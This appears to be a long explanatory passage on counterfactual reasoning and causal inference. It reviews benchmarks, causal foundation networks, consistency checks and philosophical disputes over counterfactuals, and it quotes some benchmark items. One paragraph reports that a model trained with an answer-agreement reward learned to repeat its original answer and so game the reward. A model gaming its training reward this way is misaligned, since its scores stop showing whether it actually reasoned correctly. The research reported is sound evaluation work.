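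*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) proves that for almost all structural causal models, in a precise mathematical sense, experiments leave some counterfactual questions open. With one yes-or-no cause and one yes-or-no effect, experiments leave a single number undetermined, as *Causal Inference Through the Structural Causal Marginal Problem* (2022) describes. In the earlier trial with recovery rates of 70% and 50%, that number could be the share of patients whom the treatment harms.

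The problem doesn't affect every question. Under both models, raising the dose from 4 to 6 improves the average score by 1.93 points, so an evaluator could grade that answer without choosing between them. Jin and colleagues also limited CLadder to questions whose answers follow from its premises. A correct answer on such a test is evidence that a system can reason from stated assumptions, but not that it would choose the right assumptions for Alice, since a system could get every question right without any way to choose them.

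### Whether the past may change

Evaluators who agree on the equations can still disagree about what the question means. Suppose the question is whether the day would have been hotter if the thermometer had read 30°C. Under the usual interpretation, something interferes with the thermometer while the weather stays the same, so the answer is no. Under a backtracking interpretation, the answer is yes, because the thermometer works normally and the day must have been hotter to produce that reading.

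Von Kügelgen and colleagues show how to calculate backtracking answers by keeping all the equations and changing the background factors as needed. In the pupil example, several such changes could bring homework to 3 hours.

| Why the pupil did more homework | Tutoring | Homework | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only B changed, from 1 to 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| A and B each rose to 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 | 3.5 |
| Only A changed, from 1 to 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

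The first row matches the answer under the usual reading. The other rows give higher scores because the pupil would also have had more tutoring. Choosing between the rows requires an assumption about how easily each background factor could have been different. If r is the variance assumed for changes in A divided by the variance assumed for changes in B, the expected score is 3 + r/(1 + r). The expected score is 3.5 if the two variances are equal and approaches 4 if only tutoring was likely to change.

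Under CoBe's criteria, an answer is wrong if it backtracks, meaning that it changes something that came before the event in question. In one of its stories, a high carbon content makes steel brittle, and the alloy fractures during forging. When asked what would have happened if the alloy had not fractured, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote that the carbon content was within the optimal range and the alloy held. This answer failed because it changed the carbon content, which came before the fracture. In the sample answer, the carbon is still high and the steel is still brittle, but the alloy survives anyway. An engineer who wanted to know how the fracture could have been avoided would probably find Claude's answer more useful.

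All the models in CoBe tended to change events that the new event could not have affected. Some of these changes are wrong under both readings. For example, playing music does not require a different sky, even if the professor had different reasons for playing it. But Raghavan and colleagues do not report how many failures were reasonable backtracking answers, so it's unclear how much the low scores reflect poor reasoning.

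Raghavan and colleagues argue that "would have" naturally signals the usual reading, and they found little difference between three ways of wording each request. Their argument seems right for questions about actions, but the steel question names an outcome and gives no hint of what prevented the fracture, which encourages the reader to supply a cause. In psychology studies reviewed by von Kügelgen and colleagues, people backtracked more when asked to think about the causes of the imagined event, and mostly did not when asked about its effects. The expert ratings in CoBe don't show which reading is more natural, because the experts' instructions included a backtracking answer as an example of a wrong one.

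The usual reading has an advantage for testing causal knowledge. Von Kügelgen and colleagues prove that causal models with arrows in opposite directions can give identical backtracking answers. A system could therefore pass a backtracking test without knowing whether the weather affects the thermometer or the reverse. An evaluator who wants the usual reading can ask for it by adding a sentence saying that everything before the fracture stays as it was. Comparing scores with and without that sentence would show how many failures came from the wording.

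### Grading across several causal models

The best defence of assumed causal models is that their assumptions are written down. A doctor who finds the reversing model absurd can point to the minus sign, change it and recalculate. A judge's hunch that Alice would have done better is much harder to dispute.

Some errors are indisputable when the causal model is written out as equations. In *Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning*, Du, Chen and colleagues (2025) generated data about a drink from equations in which the brand name had no effect on health. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash called the drink beneficial when it was named HealthPlus and harmful when it was named UltraSugar, whatever the data showed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet called it beneficial every time. Each model was right in two of the four combinations of brand name and the drink's true effect.

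When the data leave a question open, an evaluator can vary the assumption and see whether the answer changes. *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* makes this easier by separating what experiments can test from what they cannot. The distribution of scores at each dose stays fixed, and the analyst chooses how the scores that one patient would have under different doses are related.

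If we assume that Alice's two scores follow a joint bell curve, one number can represent that choice: the correlation, across patients, between the score with a dose of 4 and the score with a dose of 6. The correlation is 1 in the stable model and −1 in the reversing model.

| Assumed correlation | Alice's expected score with a dose of 6 | Chance that it is above 9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.93 | 100% |
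| 0.6 | 10.46 | 97% |
| 0 | 9.75 | 77% |
| −0.6 | 9.04 | 52% |
| −1 | 8.57 | 0% |

"Probably yes" is correct for any correlation above about −0.63. Someone could reject it only if they believed that patients who do unusually well on one dose tend strongly to do badly on the other.

Before reading any answers, an evaluator using such a table could discard the causal models that contradict the trial results and ask specialists which of the rest are plausible. If they say the correlation is between 0 and 1, the chance that Alice would have scored higher is between 77% and 100%, so an answer of 90% passes and an answer of 40% fails. If the specialists cannot rule out a correlation of −1, the evaluator should give full marks only to an answer that explains what it depends on.

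The evaluator could also ask the system to state its own assumption and give two grades, one for whether the answer follows from the assumption and one for whether the assumption is plausible. A system that answers no because it assumes high scorers on one dose become low scorers on the other would pass on the first grade but probably not on the second. From the answer alone, the evaluator could not tell this system from one that had made an arithmetic mistake.

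The choice of causal models remains a matter of judgement. Allowing every model that fits the data gives bounds like those in the drug lawsuit, which for Alice run from 0 to 100%. A narrower set gives more informative grades, but only if the specialists were right to exclude the other models. The models in the set may also share a mistake. Every row of the table assumes that the doses were random and that the scores follow a bell curve, so varying the correlation would not reveal an error in either assumption.

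## Training on invented causal worlds

Given a causal model's equations, a computer can answer any counterfactual question about the model. A computer can also write the equations, so a developer can generate millions of invented worlds, calculate what would have happened in each under every action, and train a system on the answers. Developers hope the system will also be right about real patients and customers, for whom nobody can calculate the answer.

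Language models trained on the measured effects of prompt edits could learn from real answers, because researchers could rerun the model. Invented worlds provide answers where no rerun is possible, but those answers are about the invented worlds, so the training is useful only if the skill transfers to real cases.

### Working out hidden noise from examples

Miller, Schölkopf and Guo (2025), in *Counterfactual reasoning*, trained small transformers, the kind of neural network behind language models, on sequences of number pairs (x, y). Each pair follows the equation y = βx + u, where the slope β is the same throughout a sequence and the random noise u differs from pair to pair. The network receives the pairs, a pointer to one of them and a new value of x. It has to predict what y would have been in that pair with the new x and the same noise.

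Suppose the list implies a slope of 2, and the chosen pair is x = 3 and y = 7. The noise in that pair is 7 − 2 × 3 = 1, so with x = 5, y would have been 2 × 5 + 1 = 11. Training scored only the final prediction, so the network had to learn on its own to account for the noise.

The largest transformer came close to the lowest possible error on new sequences. Older kinds of network also learned the task, but were less accurate when the list was short. A transformer without attention, the component that carries information from one part of the input to another, did no better than always predicting the average, even with a long list. Networks trained on a wider variety of equations made smaller errors, including on sequences drawn from a different distribution.

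Miller and colleagues prove that the method works for any equation in which x and y together determine the noise. But a correct answer also depends on how the noise enters the equation, and the list may not show that, just as trial results could not distinguish the stable and reversing models of Alice's doses. A network trained only on equations that add the noise will always answer as if the noise were added.

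### Programs with a hidden number

*Executable Counterfactuals* (Vashishtha, Dai and colleagues, 2025) used short computer programs as its invented worlds. One program takes an input x and a hidden whole number r between 2 and 8. If x is above 15, the program returns x + r when r is below 5 and x × r otherwise. If x is 15 or less, it returns r − x. Suppose the program returned 23 when x was 20. What would it have returned if x had been 10? Only r = 3 could have produced 23, so the answer is 3 − 10 = −7.

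If the question reveals that r is 3, a language model only has to trace the program. Hiding r lowered the accuracy of strong models of the time, such as OpenAI's o4-mini, by 25–40%. Some programs return only the remainder after a division, so several values of r may fit the output. The model then has to list every possible answer, and its response counts as an exact match only if the list is complete.

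The researchers trained three small Qwen2.5 models on programs with simple if-else branches. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learned to imitate solutions written by a stronger model. In reinforcement learning, the model wrote its own solutions, and training rewarded those that ended in the right answer. The table shows the percentage of exact matches for the largest model, which has 7 billion parameters.

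| Test programs | Before training | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same kind as in training | 13.9 | 59.0 | 67.8 |
| Longer, with more branches | 28.2 | 41.7 | 58.3 |
| Several hidden numbers | 17.9 | 23.3 | 36.3 |
| While loops | 3.3 | 2.1 | 8.1 |

Vashishtha and colleagues conclude that supervised fine-tuning generalizes poorly and often hurts performance on unfamiliar problems. On programs, though, fine-tuning helped all three models when the programs were longer or had several hidden numbers, and lowered scores only on while loops, for the two larger models. Reinforcement learning did better than fine-tuning on every unfamiliar kind of program, at every model size. It was also the only method that reliably helped with word problems, such as working out what a party would have cost with a different order when the bill included an unknown fee.

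A score of 8.1% on loops is still very low. According to o4-mini's grading of the written solutions, the models trained by reinforcement learning usually followed the right strategy but made calculation mistakes. With no special training, o4-mini got 74.4% of the loop problems exactly right.

The skill therefore transferred from one kind of program to another and from programs to word problems. But every one of these problems includes the equations that relate its quantities, and a model that has learned to reason from given equations still has none for a real patient.

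### Learning to read a table of records

Other networks estimate a treatment's effect from a table of real records, such as patients' features, treatments and outcomes, without being given equations. Researchers call them causal foundation models. Most are prior-fitted networks, which train on invented datasets and can then analyze a new one without further training.

Robertson, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *Do-PFN*, trained one such network by repeating four steps with millions of random causal models:

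1. Draw a causal graph, equations and noise at random.
2. Use them to generate a table of ordinary records, in which the causes in the graph determine who gets the treatment.
3. Generate more people from the same equations, but impose a treatment on each of them and compute the outcome.
4. Give the network the table, one new person's features and the imposed treatment, and adjust it to make the computed outcome more probable.

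The network never receives the graph. It has 7.3 million parameters, far fewer than a typical language model, and training took 48 hours on one graphics card.

Robertson and colleagues tested Do-PFN on 100 invented datasets for each of six kinds of causal structure. It did about as well as methods that had the true graph and significantly better than standard methods that did not. They also tested it on two real datasets, one on smartphone sales and one on law school admissions. The "true" effects there came from causal models that the researchers had fitted to the data using a widely accepted graph, so this was partly a test of agreement with those models.

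Balazadeh, Kamkari and colleagues (2025), in *CausalPFN*, used 337 real tables on assorted subjects, plus synthetic ones. From each table they picked some columns as features and relabelled two others as the expected outcomes with and without treatment. A random function of the features then set each row's chance of treatment. Treatment therefore depends only on recorded features, so there is no hidden confounding. The relabelled columns may have had nothing to do with treatment, but they give the invented worlds some of the irregularity of real data.

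The main test used 310 datasets from four benchmarks. Two of the benchmarks combine participants in the American job-training trial that LaLonde studied with people from a survey, either CPS or PSID. The table shows the average error in the estimated average effect, as a share of the true effect. The T-learner fits separate predictors to treated and untreated people. Inverse-probability weighting is the method described earlier for randomized decisions, but here the chances of treatment are estimated.

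| Benchmark | CausalPFN | T-learner | Inverse-probability weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| IHDP (infant health programme) | 20% | 21% | 24% |
| ACIC 2016 (pregnancy and birth records) | 5% | 3% | 21% |
| LaLonde, CPS | 13% | 24% | 17% |
| LaLonde, PSID | 22% | 16% | 10% |

CausalPFN was competitive at estimating average effects but not clearly the best. It was strongest at estimating how effects vary with people's features, where its average rank among 12 methods was 2.3, ahead of the T-learner's 3.6.

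These results are weaker evidence about real job training than the benchmark's origins suggest, because software generates the outcomes and only the features are real. *Causal Foundation Models* (2026) explains that outcomes in the LaLonde versions depend only on recorded features, which rules out hidden confounding by construction. CausalPFN's training worlds make the same assumption, so the benchmark does not test how well CausalPFN works when that assumption is false.

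### One table, two answers

Suppose half of a large group of patients chose to take a drug. Of those who took it, 60% recovered, compared with 40% of the others. The table describes two invented worlds that would produce these records.

| | Working drug | Useless drug |
|---|---|---|
| Who takes the drug | A random half of everyone | 75% of robust people and 25% of frail people |
| Recovery with the drug | 60% | 70% if robust, 30% if frail |
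| Recovery without the drug | 40% | 70% if robust, 30% if frail |
| Average effect | 20 points | 0 |

In the useless-drug world, half the patients are robust, but this is missing from the records. Robust patients recover 70% of the time and the others 30%, with or without the drug. Three-quarters of those who took the drug are robust, so 0.75 × 70% + 0.25 × 30% = 60% of them recovered. Only one-quarter of those who did not take it are robust, so 40% of them recovered.

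Now train two networks on a mixture of these worlds and have each estimate the average effect. The estimate with the lowest expected squared error is

share of training worlds in which the drug works × 20 points.

For the same table, a network's answer will be 18 points if the drug works in 90% of its training worlds and 2 points if it works in 10% of them. Each network is as accurate as possible on its own training worlds. Adding a million patients to the table would not change either answer, because the new records are equally likely whether or not the drug works.

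The training distribution is a statistical prior, which specifies how plausible each causal model is before any data are seen. Data can shift the network away from models that fit badly, but two models that fit equally well keep the relative weights they had in training. *Frequentist Consistency of Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Causal Inference* (2026) points out that the choice of training datasets implies a prior for every quantity someone might ask about. For example, choosing how to draw random equations also determines how common large effects are, even if the developer didn't intend it to.

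Balazadeh and colleagues prove that the estimates of such a network converge on the true expected outcomes as the table grows if, and essentially only if, the training distribution excludes ambiguities like this one. CausalPFN excludes them by training only on worlds without hidden confounding. Given records from the useless-drug world, it should therefore estimate an effect of about 20 points, and more data should narrow the uncertainty around that estimate. Do-PFN trains on worlds with and without hidden confounders, so its estimates can include uncertainty about hidden confounding. That uncertainty was about right in the one test structure where a hidden confounder left the effect unidentified, but the invented test worlds resembled its training worlds. The amount of uncertainty in its estimates for a real table depends on how common hidden confounders were in training.

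Balazadeh and colleagues also trained versions of CausalPFN on one family of curves and tested them on another. The ranges these versions gave for effects contained the truth much less often than they should have. Adjusting the ranges to fit the recorded outcomes removed the overconfidence in these tests, but it can't detect hidden confounding, because the useless-drug world fits the recorded outcomes perfectly.

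An alternative is to train a network to report every answer consistent with the data. In the example, 30% of all patients took the drug and recovered. Among the half who did not take it, anywhere from none to all might have recovered with it, so the recovery rate if everyone took the drug lies between 30% and 80%. If no one took it, the rate lies between 20% and 70%. The average effect could therefore be anywhere from −40 to +60 percentage points. *Foundation Models for Partial Causal Identification* (Bellot and Dhir, 2026) develops a network whose output is meant to cover such a range, for both interventional and counterfactual questions. Although the data determine the ends of the range, the values that look most likely within it still depend on the prior.

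### Tests on real trials

Some evidence of transfer comes from five large marketing trials. In one, a retailer randomly assigned 64,000 customers to receive an email about men's clothing, an email about women's clothing or no email, and recorded who visited its website. Balazadeh and colleagues used CausalPFN to rank customers by how much an email would affect them, then checked whether the emails had made more difference to the customers near the top.

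Across six such comparisons, CausalPFN's average score was 95.2% of the best method's, compared with 94.4% for the next method. The outcomes were real, and the network had trained on nothing like them. It did worse on full tables of about a million rows than on samples of 50,000. The test also covers only part of the problem, because the emails were assigned at random, which left no confounding to remove, and the ranking was checked only against averages over groups of customers.

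Jung, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *What You Observe Determines How You Identify Causal Effects*, compared Do-PFN, CausalPFN and a third network, CausalFM, and found that none was consistently the best. They also altered the invented worlds to test whether the estimates changed only when they should. When they reversed a confounder's influence without changing the treatment's effect, CausalPFN's estimates often changed. When they doubled the treatment's effect, Do-PFN's estimates changed too little. Leaving a confounder out of the table sharply increased most methods' errors.

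An ordinary prediction network combined with a written-down causal procedure often did as well as the causal networks or better. A critic can at least read the assumptions behind that combination, whereas those in a causal network are spread over millions of random equations.

Jung and colleagues also ran placebo tests on three real trials, estimating the effect of a treatment on something measured before it began. One trial offered unemployed people in Illinois a bonus for finding work. The offer could not have changed their earlier earnings, so the true effect was zero. Do-PFN's mean squared error on this test was 0.125, compared with 0.005 for CausalPFN and 0.002 for CausalFM. But a network that always estimated zero would have had no error. CausalFM had the largest errors of the three on the simulated LaLonde data, where the effects are not zero, so its low error on the placebo test may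 partly reflect a tendency to estimate small effects.

These tests provide reasonable evidence that the networks can handle real tables when treatment was randomly assigned, but the evidence that they can remove confounding comes from simulated outcomes. None of the tests gave a network observational records and compared its estimate with a trial's result for the same population.

### Two outcomes for the same person

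Even a perfect estimate of the average effect would not determine individual counterfactuals. In the randomized trial where 70% recovered with treatment and 50% without, a network trained on worlds where treatments never harm anyone would estimate the probability of necessity at 29%. A network trained on worlds where treatments help and harm as many people as the recovery rates allow would estimate it at 71%.

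Do-PFN and CausalPFN train on one outcome per invented person, although the software could compute both. In *Joint Learning of Factual and Counterfactual Worlds for Causal Prior-data Fitted Networks*, Danisman, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained such networks to predict both outcomes. These networks learn how a person's two outcomes tend to be related in their training worlds, so they can use the observed outcome to predict the missing one.

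They tested this on records of twins, treating the heavier and lighter baby as one person with and without a treatment. The networks received one twin's outcome and predicted the other's. Training on pairs lowered the mean squared error by 22–48%, compared with networks that used a guessed correlation between the two outcomes, taken from the range the data allowed. For Do-PFN with one recorded feature, for example, the error fell from 0.206 to 0.141.

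This is the closest any of these networks has come to a test on real individual counterfactuals, but a twin is a different baby, so the test relies on Holland's assumption that two units are alike. A network also scores better on it by predicting that the two outcomes will be similar, because twins' outcomes usually are. In the invented worlds where Danisman and colleagues could calculate the correlation between the two outcomes, it was usually above 0.8. They argue that positive correlations are also typical of real treatments, which is plausible. But if a drug helped the patients who would otherwise do badly and harmed the rest, as in the mirrored model, predicting similar outcomes would give wrong answers, and the trial data would not reveal the errors. Danisman and colleagues note that two equally capable networks can favour different causal models that fit the same data.

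The counterfactual world models of Balestriero and colleagues do not learn this relationship from examples. The researchers trained them only on image sequences from simulators, with one action and one outcome at each moment. The models calculated counterfactual answers using the rule that actions and disturbances add together, and the researchers then reran the simulators to check those answers. On a simulated underwater vehicle, which needed 16 times as much training data as the other systems, the predictions accounted for 90–94% of the variation in the true counterfactual outcomes.

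In a further test, the model was given an outcome and had to find the action that would have reached the goal. It succeeded in 35–69% of cases, compared with 14–23% for a planner that had the true simulator but not the outcome. The rule fails in collisions and when a disturbance, such as motor wear, changes the strength of the action itself. Engineers can inspect a motor for wear, but doctors have no comparable way to check how a patient's two outcomes are related.

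Real software could provide a stricter test than twins. Researchers could train a network on invented worlds, give it the record of one run of a real program, and have it predict the result of rerunning the program with the same random numbers but one input changed. Success would show that the skill can transfer to individual cases outside the invented worlds, though not necessarily to patients.

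## Testing whether answers to related counterfactual questions fit together

Networks trained on different invented worlds can give different answers about the same patient, and the patient's records may not show which is right. But sometimes one system's answers cannot all be true. Suppose one of its answers is that a patient would have lived if the surgeon had operated on Monday, and another is that the patient would have died whichever day the surgeon operated. An evaluator can tell that at least one of these answers is wrong without knowing anything about the patient.

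### Four rules for structural models

Any answers calculated from a structural causal model obey certain rules. Y(x) is the value Y would have if somebody set X to x, and Y(x, w) is its value if somebody also set W to w. Similarly, W(x, y) is the value W would have if somebody set X to x and Y to y.

| Rule | In symbols | Answers that break it |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency: imagining what really happened changes nothing | If X = x and Y = y, then Y(x) = y | Ana took a painkiller and her headache went away. "If Ana had taken a painkiller, her headache would have stayed." |
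| Effectiveness: an imposed change takes hold | X(x, w) = x | "If the shop had shut at five, it would have shut at six, because the owner never closes early." |
| Composition: also imposing something that would have happened anyway changes nothing | If W(x) = w and Y(x) = y, then Y(x, w) = y | "By bus, Tom would have arrived at nine and found a seat. By bus and arriving at nine, Tom would have had to stand." |
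| Reversibility: two values that each lead to the other occur together | If Y(x, w) = y and W(x, y) = w, then Y(x) = y | "After a rent cut, café B would charge £3 if café A did, and A would charge £3 if B did. After a rent cut, B would charge £4." |

Consistency is the special case of composition in which no variable has been changed beforehand. *An axiomatic characterization of causal counterfactuals* (Galles and Pearl, 1998) proved that composition and effectiveness are complete for models without feedback, where no variable affects its own causes. *Axiomatizing Causal Reasoning* (Halpern, 2000) extended the result to models with feedback and stated further assumptions, including definiteness, which requires every variable to have some particular value after any change. Reversibility is needed as a separate rule only when there is feedback, since it otherwise follows from the other rules.

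"Complete" means that every statement true in all such models follows from the rules. So if a system's answers are compatible with the rules, some structural model would produce those answers, and we cannot reject them on logic alone. But that model may not describe the real world. For example, the matching and mirrored models of the drug both obey every rule, yet they give the same patient treated scores of 0.9 and 0.1.

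Halpern proved that, when the equations always have exactly one solution, an evaluator checking whether answers fit together only has to consider the variables those answers mention. For example, if a system gives three answers about Tom's bus journey, the evaluator can ignore the rest of the town's traffic.

### A prediction about everyone implies one about the untreated

The consistency rule also connects percentages. Suppose 60% of a population took a drug, and 70% of those who took it recovered. An AI system's answer is that 66% of the whole population would have recovered if everyone had taken it.

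By consistency, the people who took the drug would still have recovered at a rate of 70%. Let r be the recovery rate that the other 40% would have had with the drug. Then

0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × r = 66%,

so r = (66% − 42%) / 0.4 = 60%. The system is committed to 60% for the people who did not take the drug, whether or not it has considered them separately.

If it answers 80% when asked about them directly, its two answers are inconsistent, because 0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 80% is 74%, not 66%. The evaluator cannot tell which answer is wrong, since either lowering 80% to 60% or raising 66% to 74% would remove the inconsistency. But the 8-point gap does set a minimum size for the error. If the records are exact and neither answer is off by more than e points, e + 0.4e must be at least 8, so at least one answer is wrong by 5.7 points or more.

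If the 66% comes from a large randomized trial instead of the system, the same arithmetic shows that 60% of the people who went without the drug would have recovered with it. A system that says 80% is wrong, and so is one that applies the trial's average of 66% to them. As in the lawsuit over Mr A's death, this holds only if the trial and the records describe the same population and outcomes don't depend on who chose the treatment. *What Counterfactuals Can Be Tested* describes which counterfactual probabilities researchers can work out from data in this way.

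Dividing by 0.4 also magnifies sampling error. If the trial's figure has a standard error of 2 points, the figure for people who went without the drug has a standard error of at least 5 points. If only 10% had gone without it, the standard error would be at least 20 points.

### Changing a premise and changing it back

Lin, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Better Think Thrice*, turned the consistency rule into double counterfactual consistency, a test for language models. The model answers a question, makes up a change to the question and answers the changed version. It then undoes the change and answers again. The last answer should match the first, because all the original premises have been restored.

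The table shows three of the published examples.

| Model and problem | Original answer | After the change | After undoing it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4, televisions sold by a shop | 25 (correct) | 20 | 25 | Pass |
| Phi-4, toys in a collection | 14 (correct) | 22 | 16 | Fail |
| Llama 3.2 3B, a man's age | 55 (should be 0) | Cannot be determined | 55 | Pass |

In the toy problem, Phi-4 restored the original total but also wrote that somebody had miscounted the stuffed animals. It failed the test even though its original answer was right. In the age problem, the man's age counted as 0 unless he was at least 63 years older than somebody else. He was 5 years older, but Llama treated the condition as met. It later restated its change instead of undoing it, then repeated its wrong answer and passed the test.

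Lin and colleagues tested six small open models from the Llama, Phi and Qwen families. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, most were more accurate than consistent. On CruxEval, which asks about short Python programs, they were generally more consistent than accurate. Lin and colleagues plausibly suggest that the models had memorized many of the GSM8K answers. Another possible reason, suggested by the toy problem, is that a model can solve a problem and still be bad at undoing a change to it.

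The test can also filter answers. If the original and final answers differ, the software discards them and has the model try again until they match, which took 3.97 attempts on average. On versions of GSM8K with an added condition or irrelevant information, filtering generally raised accuracy compared with asking once, with or without worked examples. The exception was the Qwen models on irrelevant information, where worked examples disrupted their usual reasoning, but filtering helped them too when the examples were removed. On altered CruxEval problems, it raised the Llama models' accuracy but lowered the others'. On the original GSM8K, it improved little or not at all on worked examples alone.

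The filter had several attempts at each problem, while the methods it was compared with had one. Giving those methods about four attempts per problem and taking the most common answer would show how much of the gain came from changing and undoing.

The test is also a weak check on the answer to the changed, counterfactual question, because the model can work out the final answer from the restored premises alone. If Phi-4 had answered 500 televisions to the changed question, it could still have returned to 25 and passed. Lin and colleagues argue instead that the final answer depends on getting the counterfactual answer right.

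Lin and colleagues also used agreement as a training reward. This gave slightly larger gains on the altered GSM8K problems, but the model could learn to repeat its original answer, so they had to stop training early. The age example comes from a model they deliberately trained for longer. One remedy is to run the three steps separately and give each step only the previous step's answer, which takes more computing.

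Outside mathematics problems, it may be unclear what counts as undoing a change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Debates over Counterfactual Principles* describes a game-show host who flips a coin to choose between low numbers (1, 2, 3) and high numbers (4, 5, 6), then picks a number at random from that set. The host picks 1. If the host had picked an even number from the same set, it would have been 2. But if we first imagine that the host had picked 5, and then that the host had picked an even number instead, on one natural reading the number would have been 4 or 6, because imagining a 5 also changed the coin flip. To get the original answer of 2, an evaluator has to make sure that the coin flip is also restored to its actual result.

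### Measuring a contradiction by the profit it allows

Checks like these are more useful if coherent systems also tend to be accurate. Nobody can measure whether they do directly for counterfactual questions about real people, but researchers can for forecasts, whose outcomes eventually become known. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) measured this using ten checks on related forecasts.

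They measured each contradiction by the profit a trader could guarantee from it. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 50% chance of happening and a 60% chance of not happening. The forecaster acts as a market maker, a dealer who accepts bets at these prices. A trader can move the price of either outcome. Moving it from p to q earns log(q/p) dollars if that outcome occurs and log((1 − q)/(1 − p)) dollars if it doesn't, using natural logarithms.

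The trader's best plan is to move the prices to about 45% and 55%, which add up to 100%. If the event happens, the trader loses 10.6 cents on the first price and gains 11.7 on the second. If it doesn't, the trader gains 9.6 cents on the first and loses 8.6 on the second. Either way, the profit is about 1 cent. Paleka and colleagues counted a check as failed if the guaranteed profit was at least that large. The profit grows smoothly with the size of the contradiction, so a forecaster who says 50% and 51% gets almost no penalty.

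Failures were common. On questions from prediction markets, OpenAI's o1-mini, a 2024 reasoning model, failed 58% of the checks of whether its probabilities for an event happening and not happening added up to 100%.

The table shows how strongly contradictions predicted inaccuracy, measured by the Brier score, across forecasters built on eight language models. Higher numbers mean the more coherent forecasters were more accurate. The last row gives the equivalent for errors on MMLU, a general knowledge exam.

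| Measure | Rule | Correlation, market questions | Correlation, news questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional check | P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| "And" check | P(A and B) is no higher than P(A) or P(B), and at least P(A) + P(B) − 1 | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Negation check | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| "Or" check | P(A or B) is at least as high as P(A) and P(B), and no higher than their sum | 0.14 | −0.24 |
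| All ten checks together | | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| Errors on MMLU | | 0.55 | 0.38 |

The conditional check predicted accuracy well, but the ten checks together predicted it only slightly better than the exam did. Much of the correlation may therefore reflect general ability. Paleka and colleagues left out forecasters that did worse than always answering 50%, and caution that the pattern may not hold for future models.

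Paleka and colleagues built a system that asked GPT-4o-mini related questions and replaced its forecasts with the prices the trader would choose. The adjusted forecasts were more consistent on the checks used to correct them, but they did not reliably improve in accuracy or on other checks.

An evaluator cannot simply apply the conditional check to counterfactual questions, because the check concerns events that happen by themselves. In the Freeciv example, the Komi became a republic on their own in 20% of the continuations and became rich in 70% of those, so they became a rich republic in 14%. When somebody imposed the republic, the Komi's chance of becoming rich was 50%. Multiplying 20% by 50% gives 10%, not 14%, so a system that correctly answered 50% would fail the check.

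Researchers could repeat the study with counterfactual questions about software or simulated worlds, where they can find the correct answer by changing the relevant condition and running the program again. They could then see which checks predict accuracy, although the same checks might not work as well for questions about patients.

### Rules that philosophers dispute

Some answers contradict each other only under a particular theory of what counterfactuals mean. Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis developed a theory, popular among philosophers, that uses possible worlds, which are complete ways things could have been. On this theory, "if A had happened, B would have happened" is true if B happens in the worlds closest to ours in which A happens.

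Stalnaker assumed that there is always a single closest world, while Lewis allowed ties. In a single world, B either happens or doesn't, so Stalnaker's theory implies a law called conditional excluded middle:

either "if A, then B" is true or "if A, then not B" is true.

Lewis rejected conditional excluded middle, the principle that if something had been different, either a given outcome would have followed or it would not have. His example was that Bizet was French and Verdi was Italian. It seems wrong to say that Bizet would have been Italian if the two had been compatriots, and equally wrong to say that he wouldn't have been. Stalnaker replied that it is vague which of the possible worlds where they are compatriots is closest to the actual one, but that one of the two statements is true whichever we choose.

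Probabilities provide one of the better arguments for Stalnaker. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most people say there is a 50% chance that an unflipped fair coin would have landed heads if flipped. They would presumably say the same about tails. The two statements can't both be true, so the chance that one of them is true must be 100%, as the law requires.

Todd, Rabern and Schwarz, in *Illusions of Commutativity*, object that the law implies too much. Imagine 100 identical fair coins that nobody ever flips. The law implies that there is a fact about how each would have landed if flipped, perhaps tails for the first and heads for the second, but nothing about the coins or the rest of the world could explain the difference. Supporters of the law point out that "No student would have passed if they had goofed off" sounds equivalent to "Every student would have failed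 if they had goofed off". Todd and colleagues reply that "No one here should leave" also sounds equivalent to "Everyone here should stay", yet staying may be optional. Their reply explains why the sentences sound alike, but the 50% judgement needs a separate explanation.

Structural models satisfy the definiteness rule, as Stalnaker's theory does. *From Causal Models To Counterfactual Structures* (Halpern, 2011) shows that the rule corresponds to having a single closest world. An evaluator who enforces it therefore adopts Stalnaker's view over Lewis's. Suppose a system gives a 0% chance that the coin would have landed heads and a 0% chance that it would have landed tails, because neither statement is true. Lewis could accept both answers, but the negation check would record a large contradiction. The evaluator could avoid the dispute by asking what the chance of heads would have been if somebody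 had flipped the coin, which is 50% on either theory.

Reversibility can also fail on both theories. Halpern gives an abstract example with three variables, which could stand for three friends who stayed at home. If Ann had gone to a party, Ben and Cara would still have stayed at home. If Ann and Ben had gone, Cara would have joined them, and if Ann and Cara had gone, Ben would have. These answers seem sensible, but by reversibility the last two imply that Ben would have gone if Ann had, which contradicts the first.

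The reason is that reversibility, as stated in the table, assumes that the equations have only one solution. Once Ann goes, there are two stable outcomes: Ben and Cara both go, or both stay at home. The rule is safer to apply to the cafés if each moves its price only part of the way towards the other's, because then only one pair of prices is stable.

Other rules seem logically valid but often fail for counterfactuals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) gives an example from Lewis in which Boris wanted to go to a party but stayed away to avoid Olga, who went hoping to see him. If Boris had gone, Olga would have gone. It doesn't follow that if Olga had not gone, Boris would not have gone, since he would gladly have gone without her there. Adding a condition can also reverse an answer. A match that would have lit if struck would not have lit if struck in a room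 without oxygen. Some philosophers defend these inferences by arguing that the examples change the context partway through. Until that is settled, an evaluator has no good reason to mark a system down for rejecting these inferences.

Even rewording a question can change people's answers. Suppose a light is on only when two switches are in the same position, and both are up. In experiments that the encyclopedia describes, people were much more likely to accept "If either switch A or switch B were down, the light would be off" than "If switch A and switch B weren't both up, the light would be off". The two conditions are logically equivalent, but the second draws attention to the possibility that both switches are down, which would leave the light on. A system that answered as people do would fail a check that treats the sentences as paraphrases.

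### Coherent answers that are wrong

A system can pass every undisputed check even if its answers contain no information about causes. Suppose it always answers that a different action would have made no difference. Its answers fit a structural model in which nothing affects anything else, so they break none of the four rules. It also passes when the evaluator changes a premise and then changes it back, because its answer never changes.

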